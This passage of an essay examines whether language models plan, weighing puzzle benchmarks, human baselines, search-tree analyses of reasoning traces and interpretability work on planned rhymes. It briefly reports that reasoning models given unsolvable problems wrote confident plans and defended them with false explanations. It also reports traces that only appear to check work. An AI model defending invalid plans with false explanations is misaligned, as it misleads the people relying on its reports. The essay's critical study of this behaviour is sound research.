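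The study had no human group, so it can't show whether people would have done better. Nobody seems to have measured how many people can dictate 255 correct moves without disks in front of them. Fansher and colleagues found that many people couldn't finish even five disks in 15 minutes when they had to imagine the moves. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls scoring machines against an inflated idea of what people can do "anthropofabulation", which is hard to avoid without a human group.

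### How small mistakes add up

People with a perfect method can fail on a large Tower of Hanoi because of occasional slips, and so can models. If each move is right with probability p and slips are independent, the chance of making m moves without an error is p^m:

| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
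| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | effectively 0% | 2% | 66% |

A sharp drop in success on larger puzzles therefore doesn't by itself show that a solver lacks a method, and a small improvement in accuracy per move can look like a large jump in ability.

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that genuine reasoning should get worse gradually as puzzles grow, while a sudden drop points to pattern matching. But the paper also gives the same formula for the Tower of Hanoi and points out that it produces a sudden drop, which undermines the test.

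Still, independent slips at a constant rate don't fit the Apple results very well. A first error around move 50 suggests a slip on about 2% of moves, and at that rate a model would solve the five-disk puzzle only 53% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost every time. It also sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks, though it got past move 100 with ten. So larger puzzles seem to make errors more frequent, possibly because the model's method is faulty.

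Raju and Netrapalli (2026) offer another explanation in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*. They too find that the simple formula fits poorly, and they argue that a model's errors are not independent. In their account, slight inaccuracies in how the model draws on earlier text build up until they are large enough to produce a wrong token, so accuracy stays near 100% on short tasks and falls on longer ones. Their formula uses two numbers for each model and task, which roughly represent the amount of noise and the number of plausible wrong tokens. They tested it on three models with about 200,000 prompts, using repetitive tasks such as arithmetic and reversing a list. It fitted many of the results closely but failed completely in one case.

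They present this as an alternative to the idea that reasoning collapses, and say it should cover tasks including the Tower of Hanoi. A good fit can't prove that a model is following the right method, but it makes a sudden drop much weaker evidence that the model isn't following it.

Better tests can separate the causes of failure. *LEAD* (2026) gives the model the best strategy for the Tower of Hanoi and asks it to write each move and the resulting position. A wrong move then shows that the model chose badly, while a wrong position after a correct move shows that it lost track of the disks. Early mistakes can also lead to later ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimated that between 20% and 48% of failures on three sets of more realistic tasks resembled cases where a model's earlier mistakes had led to further mistakes, though the paper acknowledges that such judgements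 are subjective.

Utsho and colleagues also ran one of the most recent tests of such puzzles, from April 2026. They gave models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro and Google's Gemini 3 Pro nine kinds of puzzle, including the Tower of Hanoi, River Crossing and Sudoku. The models did well on small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy often dropped by more than 50%. Writing longer traces didn't reliably help. Developers have since released newer models, so these results don't show where the leading models of late 2026 fail, or whether they still fail at sizes that matter.

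### The human baseline on Blocksworld

Kambhampati's group also tested people on the block problems it gave GPT-4. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) recruited 50 people online and gave each of them one randomly chosen problem. The problems had three to five blocks, and most took no more than eight steps. Thirty-nine people (78%) produced a valid plan, and 35 of those plans were as short as possible, although they weren't asked for the shortest plan.

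| | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | One each, 50 attempts in all | 600 |
| Rules | Full description | The same description |
| Example | One, which they also practised on | One in the prompt, or none |
| Notes | Advice to have pen and paper | None in the basic test |
| Answering | Wrote a plan, then matched it to actions from a list | Wrote a plan, which a program translated |
| Incentive | $1 bonus for a valid plan, nothing for an invalid one | None |
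| Valid plans | 78% | 34% with an example, 35% without |

The human figure comes from only 50 people, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 87%. An earlier version of the paper, also called *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), reports a second group in which 17 of 23 people (74%) succeeded without help. It also explains that the researchers read the participants' written plans in case the participants had made a mistake when matching them to the list.

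Most of the differences in the table favoured the people, but they may not explain much of the gap. In one version of the test, the researchers had GPT-4 write down the position before and after each action, which is a little like giving it paper. It still solved only 36% of the problems. Feedback made a much bigger difference. When a program pointed out the errors in its plans, GPT-4 solved 41 of 50 problems it had previously failed, within 15 attempts at correction. The people had no such help while solving their problem.

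Valmeekam and colleagues' results show that GPT-4 was much worse at these problems than paid people with paper. That is a safer conclusion than their own, which is that the results confirm language models can't plan even in a simple domain. OpenAI's o1 later scored 97.8%, much better than the people. Anyone who takes GPT-4's low score as proof that models can't plan needs to explain why o1's high score doesn't prove that they can.

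Sceptics usually cite the version with misleading names, on which even o1 did much worse. But Valmeekam and colleagues collected a human baseline only for the simplest version, with ordinary names. People might cope easily with the misleading names once they had written down what "attack" means, or they might struggle as they did with the monsters and globes. Without testing people on that version, nobody can tell how much of the drop is specific to models.

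### A checklist for a fair test

Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, argue that accurate claims about how well an algorithm does benefit from rigorous comparisons with people on the same task. For a test of planning, researchers would need to do the following:

1. Give people and models the same practice. A model usually can't remember an earlier attempt unless it is in the prompt, so the prompt should include any examples and feedback that people received.
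2. Allow both to make notes, or neither. If people can see the disks, the model should get the current position after each move. If the model has to work from a description alone, so should the people.
3. Decide which tools are part of the test. Software that blocks illegal moves is a tool, and so is a programming language. Someone who wants to know whether a model can get a puzzle solved should allow programs, while someone studying how it chooses moves should not.
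4. Give both enough time. There is no exchange rate between minutes and tokens, so it's better to try several limits and see whether success is still rising at the longest.
5. Give both a reason to finish. People may need payment for correct plans, and a model needs a clear instruction to write out every move. Researchers should report refusals separately from errors.
6. Make the scoring match the instructions. According to Lawsen, the Apple study asked for the shortest solution in Blocksworld but accepted any valid one, so the models may have attempted a harder problem than the one that counted. Researchers should also check that every puzzle has a solution, and let both sides correct slips or neither.
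7. Find out who has seen the puzzle before. Fansher and colleagues excluded people who knew the Tower of Hanoi, but no one can find a leading language model that hasn't come across it. A new puzzle is better, and if researchers disguise an old one instead, they should give people the disguised version too.

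## How language models search compared with how people search

A success rate doesn't show how a solver found its plans. Two players can make the same move even if one has worked through the opponent's replies and the other has recognised a familiar position. Psychologists have to infer how people search from their moves, pauses and glances. Reasoning models write out their reasoning, so researchers can look for signs of search in the text and edit it to see whether the model then chooses a different move.

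### Search trees in reasoning traces

In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) did both with 4-in-a-row. Language models have probably read much less about this game than about chess, so they are less able to play it from memory. Twenty-seven models played a tournament of 1,404 games, counting a model that played at two levels of reasoning effort as two. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic show only summaries of their leading models' reasoning, so the researchers analysed only the 14 models whose full traces they could read. These models produced 9,696 traces.

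GPT-5 read each trace and listed every move the player had explicitly considered. Suppose a player thinks about taking the centre, imagines the opponent blocking on the left or on the right, and then thinks about taking a corner instead. The resulting tree has two first moves, the centre and the corner, with two replies under the centre. To check the method, a person converted 140 traces into trees by hand. GPT-5 found the same maximum depth in 98.6% of them and exactly the same tree in 75%. When the trees differed, they typically differed by a single move.

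The trees reached an average maximum depth of 1.78 plies, so they often stopped before the opponent's first reply. Averages for individual models ranged from 1 to 3.48. Models with larger trees won more often, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B won more at high effort than at medium effort. Models that considered more first moves also won more often, but after adjusting for the number of first moves, the researchers found no such link for looking further ahead. This comparison covers only 14 models, though, and those that looked further also tended to consider more first moves, so the two effects are hard to separate.

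People playing the same game seemed to plan four to six plies ahead. Chen and colleagues warn that the methods differed, since researchers inferred people's search trees from their moves but read the models' trees from text. The real gap could be much smaller, because the human estimate includes some search that could no longer affect the choice, and a model may work something out without writing it down. The people had also practised and could see the board, whereas the models received each position as a line of letters and numbers.

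### Whether models use the deeper moves

More surprisingly, the models seemed to choose moves without using much of the search they wrote out. Suppose a trace considers moves A and B. The position right after A looks worth 5 points to the player, and the one after B looks worth 3. The trace also includes a reply to A that would reduce its value to 1, but no good reply to B. A player who used the whole tree would choose B, while one who judged only the position right after each move would choose A.

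Chen and colleagues compared these two rules, valuing positions with the same kind of pattern-counting formula as the human study. The one-step rule predicted moves better for all 13 models with enough data. It alone was right on 1,236 turns, compared with 512 for the whole-tree rule. Tree search had predicted people's moves better.

The researchers also tried a rule that could give the deeper moves any weight from 0 to 1. The best weight was close to 0 for every model. When they repeated this with a more general formula for valuing positions, the best weight was 0 for ten models and between 0.21 and 0.44 for the other three, so those three may have used the deeper moves a little.

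The one-step rule can still reflect what the opponent could do next, because it can count an opponent's three in a row as a serious danger. A model that looks ahead to a loss on the next turn and blocks it would therefore fit the one-step rule too.

Next, the researchers removed parts of the traces of three models and made each model choose again straight away.

| What the researchers removed | Turns on which each model's move changed |
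|---|---|
| The final decision | 0% to 2.1% |
| The final decision and the whole discussion of the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% |
| The final decision and the longest discussion of a rejected move | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| As in the second row, but keeping paragraphs that mention only the player's own first move | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% |
| The same, but also keeping paragraphs about the opponent's replies | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% |

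This is good evidence that the written reasoning affects the move, at least in this game. It is weaker evidence that deeper search has no effect, because a paragraph that only says a move is the strongest counts as shallow, even if the model reached that conclusion by working through several replies. Once the conclusion is written, the model may be able to choose the move without the search that led to it.

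Chen and colleagues suggest that ignoring distant positions may be sensible if a model's picture of the board gets less reliable the further it looks ahead. They also compare the models to people playing a game for the first time.

These findings all come from a single game. The 14 models were versions of DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, GLM, GPT-OSS and Llama, and stronger models have appeared since. In the tournament, the researchers couldn't read the full reasoning of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

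### Invalid moves and loops in the 8-puzzle

In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, Schepanowski and Ling (2025) found that some models lose track of a simple board. They used the 8-puzzle, a 3-by-3 grid with eight numbered tiles and one empty space. The solver slides tiles into the space until the numbers are in order. There are 181,440 solvable arrangements, and each can be solved in 31 moves or fewer.

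Four models each tried 50 sliding-tile puzzles without writing or running code. GPT-5-Thinking solved 8% from the rules alone, and 30% when the prompt included worked examples of a search method. GPT-5-mini never solved more than 8%, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one puzzle under one type of prompt, and the small model Llama 3.1 8B solved none. Gemini and Llama failed mainly by making invalid moves, such as sliding a tile that wasn't next to the empty space.

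GPT-5-Thinking's success rate rose to 68% when it received feedback and could continue from its last valid position up to three times. It was told what had gone wrong and how many moves the shortest solution needed. The puzzles it solved took an average of 24 minutes and 49 moves, when 21 moves would have been enough.

The researchers then gave the models a list of legal moves, so they no longer had to work these out. They asked for the best move, applied it and asked again. No model solved a single puzzle. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position in every trial, which ended the attempt. GPT-5-mini usually moved aimlessly until it reached the limit of 50 moves.

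This result may be less damning than it looks, because at each turn the models saw only the current board and their previous move, with no record of earlier positions. A person who couldn't remember where they had been would also find it hard to avoid going in circles, unless they worked out the whole route again each time. The models evidently didn't do that reliably. Schepanowski and Ling didn't test people, so we can't tell how well people would do under the same conditions.

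The 8-puzzle failures don't show a general limit on plan length, either. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports that GPT-5 wrote a correct plan of 1,729 steps for taking passengers to their floors in a lift. A lift can deliver passengers one at a time, but moving one tile into place in the 8-puzzle often pushes another out. The 8-puzzle results are best read as evidence about these four models, all from 2025 or earlier, on a problem where local progress can be misleading.

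### Two planning abilities

Making an illegal move and going in circles may reflect different weaknesses. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (July 2026) argued in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* that language models have at least two separate planning abilities.

"Operational reasoning" is working out whether an action is possible now and what it would change. In the errands example, this means knowing that a shopper without cash can't pay the cleaner. "Structural enumeration" is working out which situations can ever be reached and which ones, called *landmarks*, every successful plan must pass through. Having cash is a landmark because the shopper can't get a clean coat without it.

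The researchers gave 11 models 1,040 questions of eight kinds, under different conditions. They analysed the answers with a method from educational testing, which estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In the simplest version, every student has one ability. The version that Huang and colleagues prefer has two:

*chance of a correct answer = chance that the first ability is sufficient × chance that the second is sufficient*

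If these chances are 90% and 10%, the model answers correctly only 9% of the time, so strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. The analysis finds the two abilities but doesn't label them, and the researchers named them after seeing which questions depended on each.

The two-ability version fitted best on two standard measures that penalise complexity, but the improvement was small. It correctly predicted 86.1% of answers it hadn't seen, compared with 84.7% for the one-ability version, and versions with three or four abilities predicted very slightly more. The stronger evidence for two abilities is that larger models and step-by-step reasoning improved operational reasoning but hardly changed structural enumeration.

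Huang and colleagues also tried to help one model, Qwen3.5-27B, with the structural questions. They either gave it a complete, correct survey of the possible situations or had it write a program to produce one.

| Type of question | Step-by-step reasoning | Given a complete survey | Own program |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can be reached | 56.9% | 70.0% | 35.4% |
| Landmarks | 53.8% | 52.3% | 22.3% |
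| Which actions can ever become possible | 6.9% | 10.0% | 7.7% |

The first row fits the theory well. The model could use a survey but had trouble producing one, often because its program described the problem wrongly. The second row fits badly, since the theory implies that the survey should have helped with landmarks too. A more general aid, a memory of lessons from earlier attempts, raised the landmark score to 65.4%.

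There is good evidence that planning questions don't all test the same thing, and moderate evidence for this division. The researchers tested only downloadable models with up to 27 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and leading models are probably far larger. Nobody gave the questions to people, who may also find landmarks hard. In the Tower of Hanoi, fewer than half of the students mentioned one landmark, the smaller tower on the spare peg.

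### Blocksworld under other names

Renaming the actions in Blocksworld should hurt a planner that relies on familiar wording. GPT-4 solved almost none of the renamed problems, and an early version of o1 solved about half. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that some versions of the test use real words as the new names, such as "succumb" and "feast", while others use nonsense such as "tltezi".

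Corrêa and colleagues repeated the test with newer models and much harder problems. Their Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks, while the usual ones have at most five. They used eight kinds of planning problem, with 45 of each, replaced every name with a random string, and checked each plan with a program.

| Solver | Blocksworld, ordinary names (of 45) | Blocksworld, random names | All problems, ordinary names (of 360) | All problems, random names |
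|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 3 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 21 | 12 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35 | 39 | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34 | 31 | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a prize-winning planning program | 29 | 29 | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more of the ordinary problems than the planning program did. When the names were replaced with meaningless ones, it solved only about 6% fewer problems than before. A model that depended heavily on familiar names would have had a larger drop.

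The models might still depend on familiar structure. Gemini 3.1 Pro's traces show that it frequently recognised Blocksworld behind the random names. It also often used the well-known method of putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks. Like the move pattern for the Tower of Hanoi, this method works for puzzles of any size and takes little search, so a high Blocksworld score isn't good evidence of search, with or without random names.

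The other four of the eight kinds of problem are more informative, because Gemini 3.1 Pro never identified them in its traces when they had random names. It solved 141 of these 180 problems with ordinary names and 134 with random ones. It may have recognised some without saying so in its traces, but simple recall does not explain such a small drop well.

Some models still plan less well when a problem's terms are renamed. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, October 2026) reports an experiment that renamed more and more of Blocksworld's terms while leaving the shortest solutions unchanged. A language model's success rate fell from 67.5% with no renaming to 40.0% with complete renaming. The model never refused to answer, but it wrote garbled or impossible actions more often.

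Disguising a problem also makes it harder for people, mostly by slowing them down, as the monster versions of the Tower of Hanoi showed. Gemini 3.1 Pro likewise wrote much longer traces when the names were random, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens.

### Words chosen in advance

Planning might also happen inside a model without appearing in its text. In 2025, Anthropic examined how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. One couplet began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". The researchers had expected the model to write word by word and look for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

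The researchers found that internal patterns of activity associated with "rabbit" appeared at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed these patterns, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. When they artificially activated the patterns for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time, often changing the rest of the line to lead up to it.

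The model therefore chose a rhyme and then found words that led to it, although it produces only one token at a time. This is a counterexample to the idea that such a system can't plan beyond the next word. The planning is modest, though, because a rhyme is a subgoal only a few words away, and the experiment doesn't show the model comparing long sequences of actions.

Tests on other models have had mixed results. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports signs of planned rhymes in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Altering the models' internal activity could change the planned rhyme. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained simple programs to predict the rhyme from a model's internal activity. The advantage of using activity at the line break rather than at the first word of the next line grew with model size. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it rose from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest.

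By contrast, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) found in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that Qwen-3 models plan little when completing couplets, even though the larger ones rhyme more than half the time. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) looked for planned words at the line break in smaller models and didn't find them. Those models seemed to choose the rhyme only when they reached it. According to the paper, its method might miss some plans, and Anthropic had found planned words in only about half of its own poems.

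These results can be compatible, because a program may be able to read a likely rhyme from a model's activity even if the model doesn't use that information. Experiments that change the activity and then observe the text give better evidence of planning. They show that some models plan rhymes some of the time, and that a good rhyme alone doesn't prove the model planned it.

### How models ration their reasoning

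People tend to think longer when thinking is more likely to help. Reasoning models also vary the length of their traces, and MIT News reported in November 2025 that they do the most processing on the problems that take people longest. In that study, by de Varda and colleagues, trace length correlated with human response time at between 0.34 and 0.89 across seven kinds of task, according to *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025).

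Part of such a correlation could come from some questions being longer. But *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found a clear link for GPT-OSS-120B after accounting for question length. In that task, people and models chose between explanations. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that changing the effort setting on two GPT-OSS models didn't change how closely their traces followed human times.

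To see whether people and models spend extra time on hard problems well, Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, compared successful and failed attempts at the same problem. On a set of visual puzzles, people who succeeded had spent about 27% longer than people who failed. Many failed attempts were short, as if people had given up. The models' failed attempts had longer traces than their successful ones, and contained more words like "wait" and "actually" than successful traces of similar length.

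This suggests that people are better than models at stopping when they are getting nowhere, although some people missed a solution by giving up early. The evidence about models is less direct because each model tried each puzzle only once, and Wang had to compare different models' attempts at the same puzzle. A test of intuitive reasoning gave a similar result, but in a test about relations between things, successful model traces were longer in one analysis and shorter in another. Models don't always persist either, since their traces shrank in Apple's puzzle experiments.

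*Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had five reasoning models estimate who would win each of the 121 unfamiliar board games from the Intuitive Gamer study, and how much fun each game would be. The models didn't use more tokens on games that differed more from tic-tac-toe, and they used far fewer to judge fun, the vaguer question, than to predict the winner. This is only weak evidence that they ration effort poorly, since an unusual game can be easy to judge. For example, if two in a row wins on a large board, the first player wins almost at once.

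The models' estimates were often good. GPT-5's estimates explained 82% of the variation in the results of perfect play, compared with 62% for people's. But the researchers read DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces and found that it imagined playing the game fairly rarely. It more often drew analogies with games it knew or tried to calculate the answer.

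## Whether human shortcuts rebut the argument against language models

DeepSeek-R1 judged new games mostly by comparing them with familiar ones, and people rely on familiar cases too. The sceptics argued that planning requires search or some other reasoning from a model of the actions, that language models only retrieve, and that they therefore don't plan. Someone who answers that people retrieve too could be making any of three claims:

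- Retrieval can be part of planning.
- Failing on a large puzzle doesn't show that a solver can't plan.
- Language models plan in the way people do.

Each claim needs different evidence, and it's possible to accept the claims about retrieval and failure while denying that models plan as people do.

### What each claim needs

One clear example is enough to show that retrieval can be part of planning. Students in the three-step game, for example, simulated a step or two and then used a stored value. In an example with a language model, Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4's plans to LPG, a planning program that repairs the flaws in a rough plan until it works, and counted the steps LPG needed.

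| What LPG started from | Blocksworld | Blocksworld with misleading names | Delivering packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15.8 | 15.8 | 77.5 |
| A random plan | 20.1 | 20.5 | 144.4 |
| GPT-4's plan | 8.9 | 16.1 | 51.3 |

Most of GPT-4's plans were wrong, but when the problems used ordinary names, the plans still greatly reduced the work LPG had to do. Even if GPT-4 only retrieved its plans, the two programs together were certainly planning, so retrieval doesn't rule out planning. But this hardly weakens Kambhampati's position, because he objects to retrieval without a proper check, and here LPG did the checking.

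Failing on large problems doesn't show that a system can't plan, because people and planning software also fail on them, and everyone agrees that both can plan. For example, Scorpion Maidu, the prize-winning planning program that Corrêa and colleagues compared with language models, failed on 126 of their 360 problems with a limit of 30 minutes each.

How a planner fails also matters, though, because a puzzle's size doesn't excuse every mistake. Kambhampati and colleagues report, for example, that reasoning models given problems with no solution wrote confident plans anyway and defended them with false explanations.

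To plan as people do, models would have to take similar shortcuts in similar conditions and respond in similar ways to practice and time pressure. Models tend to write more on problems that take people longer. But in 4-in-a-row, a tree search predicted people's moves best, while a one-step rule predicted the models' moves better than a tree search did. The claim that models plan as people do is therefore unproven, and probably false of the models in that experiment.

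A chess program with a library of memorised openings retrieves its first moves and sometimes loses. It still plans, because it searches millions of positions, but it doesn't plan as people do.

Defenders of language models lose little by dropping the claim that the models work like people. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that a method must be inferior if it differs from the human one. In their example, a program with a general method for addition can add, no matter how strange the method looks to us, whereas a program that looks up sums in a huge table can't, because it fails on any sum missing from the table.

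Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* argues that people don't have tidy models of the world either, only messy patterns of thought that approximate one when they work well. If so, lacking a tidy world model doesn't disqualify a language model, though its messy patterns may still be worse than people's.

### Holding machines to a higher standard

In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus concedes that many people make mistakes on the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. He doesn't think this excuses the models, because people invented computers to do long, tedious jobs without mistakes. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, he writes, "We have every right to expect machines to do things we can't." He also accuses the models' defenders of a bait and switch, in which they promise machines that will revolutionise the world and then ask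 for credit because people make mistakes too.

This is a fair answer to a company that sells a model as reliable, but it doesn't settle whether the model plans, because people wouldn't count as planning either if they were held to the standard of a calculator. Marcus himself mostly concludes that nobody can rely on language models to carry out a procedure as problems get longer and less familiar. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) replied that he cares only about whether the models are useful today, which is a separate question from whether they plan or are reliable.

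If people who can plan often fail a test of planning, a model's failure on that test is weak evidence that the model can't plan, though human failures don't excuse the model's.

Marcus also argues that people often fail for lack of memory, and that models with gigabytes of it shouldn't fail for the same reason. He is partly right. Much of that memory holds the model's weights, which it can't use for notes, but it can write notes in its reasoning trace, and the models in the Apple study usually had plenty of room left there. His claim that a bright, patient seven-year-old can solve the puzzle with practice is weaker, because he cites no experiment and a child with real disks doesn't have to remember where they are.

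Iman Mirzadeh, a lead author on the Apple study, told Marcus that the argument was never that people have no limits. Mirzadeh stressed that the models failed even when the prompt included the solution method, and concluded that "their process is not logical and intelligent". That conclusion goes too far, because accumulated slips could produce the same result.

### Checking plans and working on paper

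The sceptics have a better answer, which is that people can improve on a first guess in ways that language models may be unable to. Kambhampati grants that people sometimes correct their mistakes by criticising their own guesses, but writes that "there seems to be no basis for that assumption in the case of LLMs". When his group had language models check their own plans in 2023, the results got worse because the models approved bad plans and rejected good ones. A person who is stuck can also work through the possibilities on paper.

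People seem to check plans fairly well, at least easy ones. In another study by Valmeekam and colleagues, 48 people solved block problems with suggestions from GPT-4. Only three accepted a wrong suggestion, although GPT-4 got most such problems wrong.

Reasoning models now write traces that look as if the models are checking their work and going back when they reach a dead end. Defenders can cite these traces in reply, but their appearance isn't good evidence that the models actually do this. Kambhampati and colleagues examined models trained to write out the steps of a standard search method. Many of the traces broke the method's rules, for example by removing positions from a list that didn't contain them, yet the models could still reach the right answer after writing such traces.

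Correct plans are better evidence than traces. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, models without tools wrote plans that were sometimes more than 200 steps long. A single impossible action would have made a plan invalid, so it's hard to see how a model could write a valid one without tracking, in some form, what each action changes.

Huang and colleagues came close to testing whether models benefit from an equivalent of pen and paper. They gave models four files in which to record the situations still to explore, those already visited, the dead ends and the possible answers. For seven of the eight models that could use the files properly, using them worked no better overall than ordinary step-by-step reasoning. This supports the sceptics, but only for fairly small models.

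The same study also found some evidence in the models' favour. The researchers trained a simple program to judge from a model's internal activity whether a proposed answer was valid. The program was right 66% of the time on average, while the models' stated judgements were right 50% of the time. So the models may contain information that they don't use.

The sceptics also overrate what people can do with paper, which helps only those who have some idea of what to write on it. About a fifth of people failed the small Blocksworld problems despite advice to have pen and paper, and most of the students who had practised the Tower of Hanoi couldn't describe its whole recursive method.

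### Writing a search program

A model that searches badly by itself can write a program that searches well. Marcus and the Apple researchers object that a model may just copy such a program. This objection is reasonable for the Tower of Hanoi, but it doesn't fit a newer experiment.

Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPlan*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol write heuristics for A* search. A* is certain to find a shortest plan if its heuristic never overestimates how many actions are left. The model had to write a heuristic for each kind of problem and prove that it never overestimates. Lean, a program that checks proofs, then verified the proof. For a lift that takes passengers to their floors, the heuristic was:

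*least number of actions left = 2 × passengers waiting + passengers riding + other floors the lift must visit*

Each waiting passenger has to get on and off, each riding passenger only has to get off, and each other floor the elevator has to visit takes at least one move. With three people waiting, one riding and four floors to visit, at least 11 actions remain. The proof covers buildings of any size.

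GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded for all 13 kinds of problem. With the model's heuristics, A* solved 281 of 900 test problems of ten established kinds, compared with 221 for Scorpion, a leading program for finding shortest plans. A* also solved 67 of 270 problems of three previously unpublished kinds, compared with Scorpion's 51. The model can't have found heuristics for those three kinds on the web, though it could have drawn on similar ones.

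Kambhampati had said that finding a shortcut is reasoning only if one can establish from first principles that it is correct. A proof that a shortcut never goes wrong seems to meet that condition. However, Lean reported errors along the way, and A* did the searching. The experiment is good evidence that a model can work out how a kind of problem behaves, but it doesn't show that the model searches when it writes a plan itself.

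### How strict the definition should be

The original argument would hold under a strict enough definition of planning. If planning requires a search that is exhaustive or guaranteed to succeed, a language model that writes out a plan isn't planning. But by that definition people rarely plan either, because they discard options without fully exploring them, stop searching early and settle for the first option that seems good enough.

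A loose definition has the opposite problem of counting too much as planning. If adapting a remembered plan is enough, a shopper who follows last month's route but skips a closed shop is planning, and so is a model that changes the names in a familiar plan. Showing that a model only retrieves plans would then not show that it can't plan, and the question would be how well it adapts them.

Nebel and Koehler proved that adapting an old plan can be very hard in the worst case. *On the Complexity of Case-Based Planning* adds that even a library of old plans makes only some problems easier, not planning in general. *Parameterized Complexity Results for Plan Reuse* (2013) describes related work which found that stored plans can make a problem tractable if it differs from a stored problem in only a fixed number of facts. So a system that could adapt its plans to any new problem would have an ability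 as impressive as planning from scratch.

*A Domain-Independent Algorithm for Plan Adaptation* estimates when adapting an old plan takes less search. Suppose the new plan needs *n* steps with *b* options at each, and the old plan needs *k* changes. Adapting has one more option at each point, so it is likely to be faster when:

*(b + 1)^k < b^n*

With three options at each of ten steps, planning from scratch means considering 59,049 sequences. Adapting an old plan means considering 256 if it needs four changes and 16,384 if it needs seven. With eight changes the number is 65,536, so it's better to start again. Replacing a wrong step counts as two changes, so a plan with four wrong steps reaches that limit. The estimate leaves out the work of finding the old plan.

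It would be useful to measure language models in this way, by how different a problem can be from the closest familiar one before their plans stop working. But outsiders seldom know what the closest example in a model's training was.

### Degrees and kinds of planning

Saying that planning comes in degrees resolves the dilemma only for a single measure, such as how many steps ahead someone looks. Planners rank differently on different measures. Someone who knows the move pattern for the Tower of Hanoi can solve it without looking ahead, while a beginner at 4-in-a-row may look several moves ahead and still lose. A single scale would hide such differences, including the one between the two abilities that Huang and colleagues found in language models.

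It's more informative to distinguish kinds of planning. A planner may adapt an old plan, simulate a few steps, compare many sequences, or work out a method that solves every problem of a type. People do all of these at different times. But this approach also lets anyone defend any system by inventing a kind of planning to suit it.

To avoid this, each kind of planning should be tied to a prediction about which problems the planner will find difficult. A system that mainly adapts old plans should do worse as problems become less familiar, even when they stay short. If it mainly simulates and knows the rules, length should hurt its performance more than unfamiliarity does.

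This answer drops the simple question of whether language models plan, but it makes disagreements easier to settle because researchers can test each prediction separately, as they did for familiar words in the renaming experiments.

### A sceptical argument that survives

The sceptics don't need to claim that planners never retrieve, or that people can solve large puzzles. They can argue instead:

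1. A dependable planner can tell when a remembered or guessed plan won't work, and then repairs it, finds another or admits to having none.
2. Most people can do this for small problems if they have paper, time and a reason to try.
3. Language models without an outside checker do it much less reliably when problems are larger or less familiar than those in their training.
4. So a language model's success on familiar problems is not a good reason to trust its plans for unfamiliar ones.

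The conclusion doesn't depend on the second premise, which is there to show that people can meet the standard. Kambhampati and colleagues already hold a similar view. They describe reasoning models as better at generating candidate plans, but say an outside program should still check those plans, and they report that adding such a checker made o1 more accurate. Kambhampati told Marcus that he thinks of reasoning models as "learning to approximate the unfolding of an algorithm over increasing inference lengths". If that is right, more training should extend the range of problems the models can handle, but they should still become unreliable beyond that range.

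The third premise is the most vulnerable. The tests of self-checking date from 2023, and those with unsolvable problems used models from 2024 and early 2025. Gemini 3.1 Pro has since outperformed prize-winning planning software on problems far larger than the ones in those tests. The following results would count against the repaired argument:

- Models recognise unsolvable problems while still solving very similar ones that do have a solution. Recognising the unsolvable ones isn't enough, since a model could do that by giving up on anything difficult.
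- When researchers plant an error in a plan or change a rule partway through, models find the problem and repair the plan as often as people with paper do.
- On kinds of problem that nobody has published, models do about as well as on familiar problems of similar size and difficulty.
- An outside checker adds little, because the models have already caught their own mistakes.
- People given the same unfamiliar problems, notes and time fail as often as the models. This would leave the warning about trust in place, but it would refute the suggestion that people meet a standard which models don't.
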